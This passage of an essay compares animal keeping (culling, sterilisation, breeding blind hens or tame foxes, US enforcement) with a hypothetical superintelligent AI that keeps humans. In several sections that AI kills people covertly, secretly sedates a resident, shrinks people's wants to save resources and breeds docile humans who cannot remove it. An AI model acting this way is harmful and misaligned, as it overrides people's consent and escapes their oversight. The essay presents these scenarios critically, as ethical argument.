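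Defenders of culling have a better reply to critics who eat meat. Zoo lions need meat, and a surplus antelope can replace a slaughtered cow, so culling the antelope need not increase the number of animals killed. Someone who eats beef will find it hard to explain why the antelope's death is worse than the cow's. The argument doesn't apply to culling baboons that aren't needed for food, and anyone who thinks killing the cow was also wrong can reject it.

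### Putting humans in the argument

Suppose the AI in the hypothetical town of ten thousand adopted these premises. It has good reasons to want a healthy human population, and the town has limited land and water. Most parents say that raising children is among the best things in their lives. The AI can also kill people without their feeling or suspecting anything. It therefore encourages everyone to have large families and makes room by killing people whose children have grown up. The furniture maker, who is fifty, is one of the first people it kills. If the AI instead used mean kinship to choose whom to kill, a woman with five siblings would be in more danger than an only child.

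Journalists asked two of the zoo researchers, Clauss and Meireles, whether they were also in favour of putting old people to sleep. In *Wie Menschen Zoo- und andere Tiere nutzen*, a letter to a Swiss veterinary journal, they report answering that they were not, but that they were not in favour of castrating teenagers either. This is a good answer because it reminds people that contraception is also something a keeper does to an animal. They point out that nobody would cut off a dog's legs because it ran about too much, yet owners routinely have its testicles or ovaries removed to stop it breeding.

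Clauss and Meireles attribute the difference to why people keep an animal. A pet owner looks after one particular animal, a farmer has to make a living, and a zoo maintains a population. But if the purpose determines which treatment is acceptable, the keeper can decide what is acceptable by choosing the purpose. An AI that kept humans as a reserve population could say that they were not pets and that zoo rules applied. To rule this out, the reason not to cull people has to come from the people themselves, who have plans, other people who love them, and a view about whether they should die.

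The gentler policies also take the decision away from people. An AI that gave everyone a harmless contraceptive and withdrew it only from couples it approved would kill nobody and might produce a very healthy population. But it would still be deciding who could become a parent, even if it did not select for the children's traits. Somebody else may have to decide for an animal that cannot understand what breeding leads to, but people can decide for themselves whether to have children.

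### Compulsory sterilisation in India

Governments have sometimes treated reproduction as theirs to manage. During the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended many civil liberties, India's government regarded population growth as an obstacle to ending poverty. It pressed the states to meet sterilisation targets, and the states passed the targets down to local officials. Some officials withheld teachers' salaries until the teachers had brought in enough people to be sterilised. Others made sterilisation a condition for a plot of land, a loan or a licence, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised millions of people in one year, most of them men.

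Like the zoos, the government believed that resources were limited, that the population's interest came first, and that those in charge could therefore decide who should reproduce, though it did not think people were replaceable or set out to kill anyone. Once officials had quotas to fill, they looked for people who could not easily refuse, so the poor suffered most. The Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the Emergency, heard that people had died after the operations and that doctors had sterilised unmarried men.

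Anger over sterilisation helped bring down Indira Gandhi's government in the 1977 election. The campaign also damaged voluntary family planning, because many people no longer trusted the health workers who offered it. India's birth rate has since fallen to about the level at which a population replaces itself, without another campaign of mass compulsion.

A superintelligent AI would probably not repeat the worst of this. It could put a safe, reversible contraceptive in the water, without needing quotas or police. This would spare people the injuries and the fear, but they would have even less chance to refuse than the men in India, some of whom knew when to hide. Indian voters could also remove the government responsible, while the residents of the hypothetical town, who have no council, could not remove the AI.

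### Population growth without coercion

A keeper's resources are finite, but at first the problem might be too few births. Meireles and colleagues compare the ageing of zoo populations to that of human ones, and Nautilus' *Your Favorite Zoo Animals Are Getting Old* (2026) cites a projection that the number of Americans aged 65 or over will rise by 42% between 2022 and 2050. Human populations age largely because people choose to have fewer children, whereas zoos make that choice for their animals.

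Better medicine could change this. If an AI ended death from old age, even small families would make the population grow. Suppose a generation of 3,000 people forms couples who each have two children, and later generations do the same. The population would grow by 3,000 every thirty years or so. With three children per couple, each generation would be 50% larger than the last, and the one born after three centuries would number about 173,000. Like a zoo, the AI would have filled the available space by taking good care of those already in it.

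The AI could do a lot to limit population growth before forcing anyone to have fewer children. It could give contraceptives to everyone who wanted them and make sure nobody needed children for support in old age. It could publish honest forecasts of what larger families would mean for land, water and housing. If people enjoy having children around, it could help aunts, neighbours and friends share in raising them. Some people would still want five children, but others would want none, and the forecast depends only on the total.

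Incentives to have small families are harder to judge because poor people may not be free to refuse them. In India, an official could offer a plot of land for a vasectomy, and a man with nowhere to live can hardly turn that down. An AI that controlled all food and housing could make almost any offer coercive in this way. It could reduce the danger by first guaranteeing everyone a decent life, whatever the size of their family, and offering only luxuries as incentives. It should not withhold necessities from a third child, who had no say in being born.

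If the population kept growing despite this, people would have to live with less space each or agree on a limit. A limit that residents debated, adopted and could repeal would still bind those who voted against it, and some would have good reason to resent it. But they would have had a vote, and they could try to persuade the others to change it. The AI should also disclose what land and power it uses before asking anyone to have fewer children. If it uses half the region's land and power for its own projects, it is partly responsible for the shortage and could give up some of those projects.

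## Changing bodies and temperaments to suit the keeper

A keeper who decides which animals breed can also influence what their young will be like. If animals do badly in their housing, the keeper can change the housing or breed animals that suit it better. For example, hens in a crowded shed may peck out one another's feathers. The farmer could give them more room or breed hens that do less damage.

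People change animals in three main ways. Surgery alters a living animal, as when a farmer trims a hen's beak, docks a piglet's tail so that other pigs can't bite it, or has the farm cat declawed. Breeding for form or yield changes the bodies of later generations, and has produced dogs with flat faces and chickens that gain weight faster than their legs can comfortably bear. Breeding for temperament changes how animals feel and behave. This change is the hardest to notice because a calm animal looks well kept.

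Surgery is the easiest of these changes to give up because its effects are not inherited. Chicks hatch with whole beaks even if farmers have trimmed hens' beaks for generations. But a breeder who has only flat-faced dogs may have to cross them with another breed to get longer muzzles back.

### Surgery on the individual

A hen feeds and explores with her beak, and a cat climbs with its claws. Good pain relief answers only part of the objection to these operations, because the animal must still live without what was removed.

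Danish rules on dogs address both the pain and the loss. An order published by Retsinformation, Denmark's legal database, requires a vet to carry out any castration, with an anaesthetic and longer-lasting pain relief. It also bars owners from showing dogs with docked tails or cropped ears, except for some lawfully docked dogs and those that needed the operation for veterinary reasons. The ban removes the motive for any owner who docks tails to win prizes. A similar ban would do little for pigs, because farmers dock pigs' tails to prevent biting and will have that reason until they change the pens.

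Some animals need surgery because of how people have bred them. In Norway, vets deliver 49% of English bulldog litters by planned caesarean, and 32.5% of the bitches that try to give birth naturally have an emergency one, according to *HR-2023-1901-A* (2023), a Supreme Court of Norway judgment on whether breeding such dogs is legal. So about 66% of litters are delivered by caesarean. Some of these operations may happen because breeders prefer to plan them or because the bitches are overweight.

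### The Norwegian case against two breeds

In 2020 an animal protection society sued the Norwegian Kennel Club, two breed clubs and six breeders over the breeding of bulldogs and Cavalier King Charles spaniels. Section 25 of Norway's Animal Welfare Act forbids breeding that harms animals' physical or mental functions, reduces their ability to behave naturally, or "causes general ethical reactions". The trial court ruled against breeding either dog. The appeal court ruled only against breeding the Cavalier, and in October 2023 the Supreme Court upheld that result by three votes to two.

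A Cavalier's skull is usually too small for its brain, and many Cavaliers develop fluid-filled cavities in the spinal cord. When 89 Norwegian breeding dogs, presumably among the healthiest, were scanned, about 62% had cavities. Many dogs with these cavities show no sign of pain, but the court accepted that at least 15% of Cavaliers suffer from painful disease. An affected dog may howl when someone lifts it, or scratch at an itch that has no cause in the skin. Drugs reduce the pain but do not cure the condition.

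The clubs replied that they now scan dogs and allow only the safest pairings. An expert witness thought similar methods in England would take decades to achieve anything. The majority held that the law applies to the dogs' current condition, and that the prospect of improvement matters only in borderline cases or where breeders can show quick progress.

Bulldogs are bred to have flat faces, which leave too little room for the soft tissue in their airways. Vets grade the resulting breathing trouble from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).

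| Survey of bulldogs | Grade 0 or 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 (66 dogs) | 56% | 28.8% | 15.2% |
| Britain, 2022 (over 700 dogs) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Norway, 2019 to 2023 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Breeders probably brought their better dogs to the 2022 survey, so the real improvement may be smaller. The court still allowed breeding from dogs with grades 0 and 1, but warned that it might decide differently if severe cases did not soon become rarer. The Norwegian Kennel Club's *English Bulldogs can still be bred* says the ruling changes nothing in practice for organised breeding, because the club already required the tests. Science Norway's *Why Norway has banned the breeding of Cavalier King Charles Spaniels* reports that a Norwegian professor thinks the court was wrong about bulldogs.

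The two dissenting judges thought lawmakers had left rules on established breeds to the authorities. Dyrebeskyttelsen Norge, the society that brought the case, complains in *Innspill hundeavlsforskriften* (2024) that a draft of those rules would leave the food safety authority unable to do its main job. According to Fakti's *Why Norway Banned Cavalier Breeding*, Norwegians may still own, sell and import Cavaliers, so a buyer can get a dog with the same skull from abroad. Denmark has instead required heart and brain scans for Cavaliers and breathing tests for pugs and bulldogs since July 2025, according to the Danish Kennel Club newsletter *Nyhedsbrev om ny hundelov* (2025).

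The Norwegian judges also had to decide what natural behaviour means for a dog. They based their answer on the breed as it is now, observing that the bulldog had changed from a bullfighting dog into a family dog. This is sensible for bulldogs, which surely don't suffer from no longer fighting bulls. But it lets a breeder who changes how animals behave also change the standard by which a court will judge the animals' treatment.

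### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known attempt to breed for temperament began in Siberia in the late 1950s, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to produce tame silver foxes. He started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms. As Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) explain in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, an experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage, and Belyaev bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear.

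Within about ten generations, Belyaev had foxes that sought human attention. Some also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, traits Charles Darwin had noticed in other domestic animals. Belyaev concluded that selection for tameness alone had produced these physical changes. His result became the main evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that supposedly appear together when people domesticate a mammal. One proposed explanation is that selection for tameness alters the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that helps form many of the affected tissues.

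Lord and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, although many accounts of his work said he had started with wild foxes. Farmers on the island had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and selected them for unusual coats. A Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show foxes on the island feeding calmly beside people, and one lying in a man's arms.

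| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already on the Canadian farms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is significantly more common in the selected population, and is more likely in the tamer animals in that population. They found that the evidence did not meet all three conditions for any species, including the fox. Both groups of Russian foxes descended from few animals, so chance could have made white spots more common in one of them.

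Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the experiment from the start, disputes the criticism, though she concedes that under 10% of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder also objected in a letter, *Straw Foxes* (2020). Lord and colleagues found no data for many of the traits, so a weaker version of the syndrome could still exist. But the experiment can no longer show that floppy ears and white coats result from tameness in a wild animal.

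The criticism does not refute the change in temperament. The foxes selected for tameness differ genetically from unselected foxes in how they develop socially, and they had lower levels of stress hormones. They therefore probably found life in a cage easier, although nobody had improved the cages.

Norwegian law might not accept that as a justification. Section 25 protects mental functions as well as physical ones, and the ministry wrote in its explanation that, in principle, breeding should not be intended "to compensate for deficiencies in the environment". It is hard to say whether breeding calm foxes would break this rule, since calmness is not obviously a defect. The ministry's examples of forbidden breeding were furless cats and blind hens that do not peck.

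### Blind hens

Blind hens are the standard example of disenhancement, removing a capacity from an animal so that it suffers less in the conditions its keeper provides. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to a 1985 experiment by Ali and Cheng. Hens with a mutation that made them blind from hatching did not peck one another's feathers out. They also laid more eggs on less feed than sighted hens, and showed no other obvious welfare problems.

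Later studies found that blind chickens had trouble finding food and spent less time close to the flock. Some walked in circles or bumped into things. In one unpublished experiment, nearly 30% of the blind chicks died in the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the sighted ones. In their 1985 study, Ali and Cheng observed hens only from 20 to 28 weeks old, so they would have missed deaths like these. Sandøe and colleagues suggest that heavy feather-pecking among the sighted hens in that study also made the blind ones look better off than they were.

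So farmers have no good welfare reason to breed blind hens at present. In *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008), the philosopher Paul Thompson argues that most people feel strongly that disenhancement would be wrong even if it worked. He also argues that philosophers who try to justify this feeling tend to commit fallacies or assume what they set out to prove.

The philosopher Bernard Rollin proposed that genetically altered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock would have been without the alteration. This principle rules out a pig that grows faster but has painful joints, while permitting a blind hen if it suffers less than a sighted one in the same shed.

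Rollin's principle is weak because the keeper sets the conditions in which the new animals are compared with their parents. Suppose hens in a roomy barn have a welfare of 6 on a ten-point scale. The farmer doubles the flock, which lowers their welfare to 3, and then breeds a hen whose welfare in the crowded barn is 4. He doubles the flock again, welfare falls to 2, and he breeds a hen whose welfare is 3. Both new breeds satisfy the principle, because each is better off than its parents would have been in the same barn. Yet welfare has fallen by half, from 6 to 3. Rollin could reply that the crowding was wrong and that other rules should forbid it. But being able to alter the hens makes crowding more profitable, so those rules would have to be strict.

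### Who has been wronged?

A farmer who blinds a sighted hen takes away her sight, but a hen bred to be blind never had any sight to lose, and if the farmer had chosen different parents, a different hen would have hatched. This makes it hard to say that the breeding harmed her, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem. Sandøe, Clare Palmer and colleagues conclude that existing theories of animal rights provide no argument against breeding blind hens beyond their argument against breeding hens for use at all.

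The argument depends on how the blind hen is produced. If a technician edits an embryo that would otherwise have become a sighted hen, one can reasonably argue that the same hen has lost her sight, just as if someone had blinded her later. But it would be odd if editing the embryo were a serious wrong and breeding from blind parents were not wrong at all, since the two hens would live identical lives.

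From a welfare point of view, breeding blind hens that suffer less is an improvement and wrongs nobody. But Sandøe and colleagues point out that it may still be a mistake if it stops farmers from looking for a housing system in which sighted hens do well. They think that anyone who rejects a real improvement when no better one is available must explain why another principle matters more than the hens' suffering.

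A writer on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog defends removing farm animals' capacity to feel pain, because growing demand for meat will otherwise make more of them suffer. The extreme case is an animal that feels nothing at all. In *Should We Genetically "Disenhance" Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their "Welfare"?*, the campaign group United Poultry Concerns recalls an engineer's prediction that chicken farms would come to resemble rows of heart-lung machines for the brain-dead. Such a chicken would not suffer, but it would not be better off, because it would have no welfare.

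Others appeal to the animal's integrity, or to its *telos*, the nature that makes a pig a pig. Webster, who helped to shape the Five Freedoms, holds that a stall can insult a sow's nature even if nobody can show that she suffers in it, and he rejects blind hens for the same reason. But breeding changes the nature he wants to respect. A hen from a blind line arguably has a blind hen's nature. Rollin also used *telos* but wrote that it "is not sacred", and saw no problem with changing an animal's nature if that made it happier and harmed nobody else. To object to this, Webster has to say that hens should resemble their ancestors even when the difference does not matter to them, which is hard to defend.

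A third answer concerns the keeper's motive. The farmer created the crowding, profits from it, and has removed the hen's ability to react to it when he could have ended the crowding instead. This explains much of the disgust people feel, and it fits the Norwegian ministry's rule. But a better motive would not help the hen, and someone who wanted to spare hens pain might breed the same bird.

Giving weight to motives can also favour the keeper. The Norwegian judges thought that breeding pets for looks deserved no protection, but that the law should tolerate more strain in farm animals because they serve a more important purpose. An AI that thought its own projects very important could use this reasoning to justify almost any change to humans.

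The keeper's motive is still useful as evidence, because a keeper who would save money by altering the animals has a reason to overestimate how much the animals benefit. People who wanted cheap eggs might have overestimated the benefit in this way after the 1985 experiment.

### People who want less

In Racine's (2017) *Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement*, a teaching case for ethics classes, a student wonders whether the arguments for disenhancing animals would also support disenhancing people. *Are we the Wolves now?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that breeds humans to be docile, predictable and placid, perhaps by encouraging certain couples at first and later by editing genes. Such people might suffer far less than we do, and the writer finds it surprisingly hard to say what would be bad about that.

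The essay is speculative and contains no evidence that any AI would want to do this. Breeding alone would be slow. Because foxes breed every year, Belyaev produced ten generations in about a decade, but ten human generations would take about three centuries. Nobody knows how far upbringing would counteract the selection. Drugs and persuasion, however, could work within one lifetime.

The temptation for a keeper is easy to show with a crude measure. Let a person's contentment be

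C = h / w

where h is what she has and w is what she wants. A woman who wants ten things and has eight scores 0.8. The AI can raise her score to 1 by giving her two more. It can also raise it to 1 by reducing her wants to four and supplying only those, at less than half the cost. A standard that measured only contentment would approve of both methods equally, and an AI with other uses for its resources would choose the second.

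A better measure would also count enjoyment, so the AI would score lower if its drug left people joyless. But the AI could still score well by making people who needed very little to enjoy themselves.

In the hypothetical town, the furniture maker misses swimming in the river. The AI could talk to her every evening until she no longer cared, put a mild sedative in her tea, or choose embryos so that her grandchildren were unlikely to mind such things. Persuasion or sedation would improve her grades, and embryo selection would give her grandchildren excellent ones. If the AI persuades her, she may later meet a swimmer who changes her mind back. If she discovers the sedative, she can at least complain. Her grandchildren would have no earlier preference to recover, and they might not be inclined to ask what the AI had done.

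Their approval would not settle the matter either. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* cites a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten and recommends parts of its body to the diners. Someone bred the cow to give that answer, so the answer is very little evidence about whether the diners should eat the cow.

### Education, medicine and chosen change

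Parents and teachers also change what children want, usually without asking them. This is acceptable partly because a good education leaves pupils better able to disagree with their teachers. Many schools have instead trained children never to question the staff, and so did to them roughly what Belyaev did to foxes.

A drug that dulls distress may be treatment or control, depending on who chooses it and why. A depressed man who asks his doctor for an antidepressant takes it for his own reasons and can stop. If a nursing home sedates him because it is short of night staff, it is changing him to suit its staffing, even if he sleeps well.

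People also choose to want less, as when a monk trains himself to live without possessions or a woman takes a drug to reduce her appetite. Neither needs rescuing, because each chose the change while still having the desires it would remove. The AI took that choice from the furniture maker when it drugged her tea.

Few people would object to sparing a child a painful inherited disease, even though an embryo cannot decide anything. The Norwegian court likewise left open the option of crossing Cavaliers with other breeds to produce puppies without the painful conditions. A dog whose skull has room for its brain is better off wherever it lives, while a blind hen could be better off only where sighted hens attack one another. A keeper should therefore ask whether a change would still help if the housing were better. A change that would not is easier to defend when the keeper can't improve the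 conditions, as when a shepherd breeds sheep with thick coats for a cold hill. A superintelligent AI could improve most conditions, so it could seldom use that defense.

Some changes would pass this test and still be worrying. Suppose the AI offered every couple in the town a choice of embryos and told them honestly which were least likely to become anxious or angry adults. Most parents might choose the calmer child, who would probably be happier anywhere, and no family would have done anything wrong. After a few generations, though, the town might have hardly anyone who would get angry enough to protest when the AI closed a river. No couple could prevent this by choosing differently for one child, so the residents would need to discuss it together before most of them were too calm to care.

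## Standards written by keepers and the gap between law and practice

Norway's Supreme Court could rule on the breeding of Cavaliers because legislators had written a rule about it and an animal protection society could sue. Most kept animals have less protection. The law may not cover them at all, or may allow whatever their keepers usually do. Even a good rule does little if nobody checks whether keepers follow it, or if there is almost no penalty for breaking it.

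### Animals outside the law

The main US law on kept animals is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025), the Act's sponsors wanted to stop people from stealing pets and selling them to laboratories, so from the start it protected owners as well as dogs and cats. In 1970 Congress extended the Act to other warm-blooded animals used in research or exhibitions or kept as pets. But the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *The Animal Welfare Act* reports that the agency in charge immediately read "warm-blooded animal" as excluding birds, rats and mice.

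Opponents of animal experiments spent years trying to reverse this exclusion. According to AAVS (2017), an anti-vivisection society, a judge found it unlawful, but it stayed in force because the groups bringing the case lacked standing (the legal right to sue). In a later case a judge granted one plaintiff standing, and in 2000 the government settled and agreed to begin writing rules for these animals. Two years later Congress changed the Act to exclude birds, rats and mice bred for research.

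A laboratory with hamsters in one room and mice in the next therefore has to meet the Act's standards only for the hamsters. Other rules, such as research grant conditions, may protect the mice. But no difference between the two species seems to justify treating them differently. Hamsters are popular pets, while laboratories use so many mice and rats that including them would have cost much more.

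The Act also leaves out cold-blooded animals and animals raised for food. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, no federal law protects farm animals until they leave the farm. Even then, the federal laws on slaughter and on rest during transport do not cover poultry, which make up 98% of the animals raised for food. No federal welfare law sets the size of a hen's cage, although a dog breeder needs a federal licence to sell puppies to pet shops.

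### When custom defines cruelty

The states have their own laws against cruelty, and many of these laws once applied to farms. In a 1996 count, the lawyer David Wolfson (2013) found that 28 states had exempted farming practices that were "accepted", "common", "customary" or "normal". *Beyond the Law* (2020), a reprint of his article, reports that seventeen had changed their laws this way within ten years.

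Suppose one pig farmer in a hundred keeps sows in stalls too narrow to turn around in. A prosecutor could argue that this is cruel. If sixty of the hundred later do the same, the practice is common, and in a state that exempts common farming practices the prosecutor no longer has a case, even though the stalls are just as narrow. Wolfson concludes that these laws let the farming community define cruelty for itself.

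He also infers that some farming methods might have been illegal before the exemptions, since otherwise farmers wouldn't have needed them. This is plausible but not certain, because farmers may have wanted protection from prosecutions that would have failed anyway. An exemption can also be reasonable, since a prosecutor who has never worked on a farm might mistake a necessary but painful treatment for abuse. But legislators could address that problem by hearing evidence on each treatment and listing the ones they allow. A new practice would then not become legal just because it became common.

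A rule based on custom would be even weaker under a single superintelligent AI, because if one AI kept everybody, whatever it did would be customary from the first day. With farmers, sixty of a hundred might each have to adopt a practice before it becomes common, and the other forty may show that it is unnecessary.

### Who inspects

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces the Animal Welfare Act through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). In its 2027 budget papers, USDA reports that APHIS oversaw about 16,500 licensees and registrants in 2025 and completed about 9,800 inspections. Of these, 5,255 were routine unannounced visits, and inspectors found about 97% of the sites "substantially compliant". USDA uses this term to mean that inspectors found no breach that affected the animals' welfare.

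*Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections* (2025), an audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, gives a much worse impression. Auditors went with inspectors to see whether a sample of breeders had corrected earlier breaches, and 80% of the breeders still had at least one. The problems included untreated eye disease, contaminated food and dogs without water.

Both figures could be accurate. The auditors went to breeders with a record of problems and counted every breach, while the 97% covers all kinds of sites and excludes minor breaches. But the audit also gives a reason to distrust the 97%, because inspectors who don't check a whole site can miss breaches. In 57% of the routine inspections the auditors watched, the inspectors left something out, such as the medicines or some of the enclosures. At one site, two inspectors did not notice that the dogs had no water until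 the auditors told them, and only one of them then put it in the report.

Inspectors also missed the agency's schedule at 95% of the breeders the auditors selected, partly because software had miscalculated the due dates. The agency failed to close 69% of the complaints about these breeders on time. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency had 115 inspectors and inspection supervisors in March 2025, down from 130 the year before. That is about one for every 140 licensees and registrants.

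The horse-show industry does much of its own inspecting. Some trainers use chemicals or devices to hurt a horse's legs so that it steps higher, which is called soring and is illegal. Show managers may hire inspectors licensed by industry organisations, which USDA certifies. The two groups of inspectors found very different things in 2025:

| | Inspected | Breaches found or suspected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
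| Industry-licensed inspectors | 41,899 entries | 555 | 1.3% |
| Government inspectors | 314 horses | 75 | 24% |

If the government's inspectors had suspected breaches at the same rate as the industry's inspectors, they would have reported about four horses instead of 75. But the samples are not comparable, because government inspectors attended only 13 events and may have chosen ones where they expected breaches. They also counted suspected breaches, not confirmed ones. A fair test would have both groups examine the same horses without seeing each other's results. Still, a show manager who wants trainers to come back has a reason to prefer a lenient inspector.

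Laboratories can seek accreditation from a private non-profit body. Animal protection groups sued USDA in 2022, claiming that since 2019 it had not fully inspected accredited laboratories, although the Act requires yearly inspections. USDA replied that it gives them focused inspections instead. A court dismissed the case, and the groups appealed. Focused inspections save scarce inspectors' time, but they also make mistakes by the private body less likely to be noticed.

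Zoos have a similar system. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums, the main American body, accredits zoos for five years at a time. Its inspectors and the commission that decides on accreditation come largely from zoos and aquariums. They can recognize sick animals and doubtful explanations, and they can set standards above the legal minimum. But they are judging colleagues who may later judge their own zoos, and they are unlikely to question whether zoos should keep polar bears at all. The European association likewise supported Copenhagen Zoo over the killing of Marius the giraffe.

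Longer lives in accredited zoos would not prove that accreditation helps animals. Zoos that can afford good vets and large enclosures are more likely to apply, and their animals might do just as well without it. A better study would follow zoos before and after accreditation and compare them with similar zoos that were never accredited. Researchers would also need to measure pacing, illness and deaths directly, because a zoo's score on the association's checklist mainly shows that it has learned how to meet the association's requirements.

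### What happens after a breach

An inspector who finds a breach can set a deadline for correcting it. If the keeper ignores the deadline, the agency can issue a warning, agree a financial settlement, seek a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. The table compares two recent financial years.

| Under the Animal Welfare Act | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensees and registrants | about 17,500 | about 16,500 |
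| Inspections | about 9,700 | about 9,800 |
| Cases opened | 209 | 240 |
| Official warnings | 134 | 275 |
| Money from settlements | $461,675 | none |
| Civil penalties | $606,583 | $5,500 |
| Licences suspended or revoked | 16 | 3 |

From 2024 to 2025, warnings doubled while financial penalties fell by more than 99%. Enforcement in 2024 may have been unusually strict, but penalties and settlements in 2023 also came to more than $250,000. The 2025 total of $5,500 was 33 cents per licensee and registrant. APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries* states that an official warning "is not a penalty, nor is it an enforcement action", so more warnings do not make up for the drop in penalties.

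In 2025 the same agency won an order for $210,000 against someone who had moved horses between states without proper documents, which risked spreading an infectious disease. That penalty was 38 times the year's total fines under the Animal Welfare Act. A heavy fine makes sense because an outbreak could ruin other people's herds. But those owners can also complain to the government about their losses, which a neglected dog cannot do.

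Vet Candy's *USDA Faces ‘Impossible’ Task in Overseeing Lab Animal Welfare Amid Shrinking Workforce* partly blames a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that made it harder for the agency to impose fines without a jury trial. The ruling may explain much of the fall in fines, though probably not the fall in revoked licences. The Inspector General's auditors found that the agency had followed its own procedure for acting against breeders. If so, tougher penalties would require changing the procedure itself.

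MyChesCo's *Hundreds of Puppy Mill Violations, Zero Penalties, ASPCA Finds in USDA Review* reports that licensed dog dealers turned inspectors away more than 150 times in 2025. The ASPCA is a campaigning organisation, and "zero penalties" may need qualifying, since the official figures include a $1,000 penalty against a breeder of unspecified animals. But if a missed inspection usually leads only to another visit, a breeder who expects to fail has a strong incentive to be absent.

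Politicians disagree about whether to enforce the Act more strictly. Humane World Action Fund (2026) criticizes a House committee for encouraging the agency to work "collaboratively" with licensees who break the rules. The legal news site Mondaq describes a joint promise by four federal departments to strengthen enforcement, though without any new legal duties. The 2025 figures cannot show whether the departments will keep that promise.

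### The keepers' case

Keepers have some good arguments for writing standards themselves. They know their animals, and outsiders can be wrong about what is good for the animals. For example, the Brambell committee advised against a wire floor that hens turned out to prefer. Keepers also know what a rule would cost and whether anybody could follow it. If a rule makes eggs much more expensive in one country, shops may import eggs from a country without the rule, which would leave hens no better off.

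They can also point to improvements. The American Kennel Club's *Current Animal Welfare Act* (2026) stresses that a licence now lasts only three years, after which the holder must pass another full inspection. In 2025 the agency carried out 1,613 such inspections and issued about 1,440 licences. Some of the difference may come from sites that needed more than one attempt, but passing does not seem to be automatic.

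Some keepers complain that inspectors are strict about the wrong things. *USDA Office of Inspector General's Audit of Dog Breeders*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, says that some zoos and marine parks had several inspections in a month over matters such as peeling paint, extension cords and enrichment for birds. If inspectors are scarce, it is fair to ask why they spend their time on paint while breeders' dogs go untreated. But enrichment is not a trivial matter, because feather-plucking and bar-biting are common in some parrots.

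These arguments support asking keepers for evidence more than they support letting keepers decide. A farmer knows better than a legislator what a larger pen would cost, but he would have to pay for it, so he has a reason to overstate the cost. Knowing how to keep sows in stalls also does not make him an authority on whether sows should be kept that way.

### Where cost meets sympathy

Farmers, laboratories and zoos help write the rules for kept animals, as do campaigners, vets and politicians. The animals themselves cannot propose a rule, check whether keepers follow it, or hire a lawyer when someone breaks it. A rule that costs keepers money therefore tends to pass only if enough other people care about the animals to insist on it.

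As a rough model, suppose a rule passes whenever outsiders' sympathy for the animals exceeds the burden on their keepers. The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| Proposed rule | Cost to keepers | Outsiders' sympathy | Benefit to the animals | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant water for dogs in kennels | 1 | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Twice the space for hens | 8 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Deeper bedding for laboratory mice | 3 | 1 | 6 | No |
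| A painted jungle behind the monkeys | 1 | 3 | 0 | Yes |

Deleting the column for the animals' benefit would not change any result. The painted jungle passes because visitors like it, though the monkeys gain nothing. The deeper bedding would help the mice and be fairly cheap, but it fails because too few people care about mice.

The model fits the American exclusions quite well. The Act covered dogs and cats first, and the animals it leaves out are mostly numerous, unpopular or profitable. But the model is too simple in one respect, because sympathy can respond to evidence. Ruth Harrison's book made British readers care about calves and hens they had never seen, and people can learn from a preference test that an animal wants something they hadn't thought of. The animals' interests can therefore affect the rules, but only after somebody has noticed those interests and persuaded others.

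European egg farming shows how much outside pressure can achieve. After years of campaigning by animal welfare groups, the EU banned bare battery cages from January 2012, giving farmers more than twelve years to prepare. Even so, the European Commission started proceedings against 13 member states that had not fully complied when the ban took effect, and the EU's highest court later ruled against Italy and Greece. Farmers may still use larger cages with perches and nests. These give hens more to do, but the rule is a compromise between what campaigners wanted and what farmers were willing to pay for.

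Such a rule can still be reversed after it is won. Bryant and Sullivan (2019), in *Why American Animal-Protective Legislation Does Not Always “Stick” and the Path Forward*, point out that US law treats animals as property and that protective laws are hard to pass in the first place. The settlement on rats, mice and birds was undone within two years. Laboratories had a continuing reason to oppose it, while most of the public probably never heard of it.

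### Rules that AI companies write for themselves

At present, companies rather than AI systems write the rules for how AI may treat people, and the people who run those companies are subject to human law. Like farmers and zoos, the companies help to write the standards by which others judge them.

A company can also change such a standard when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for developing more powerful models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company might only let a less careful one overtake it. A farmer who removes his cages while competitors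 keep theirs has the same problem. But that argument supports rules that bind every company, which a company cannot create by rewriting its own policy.

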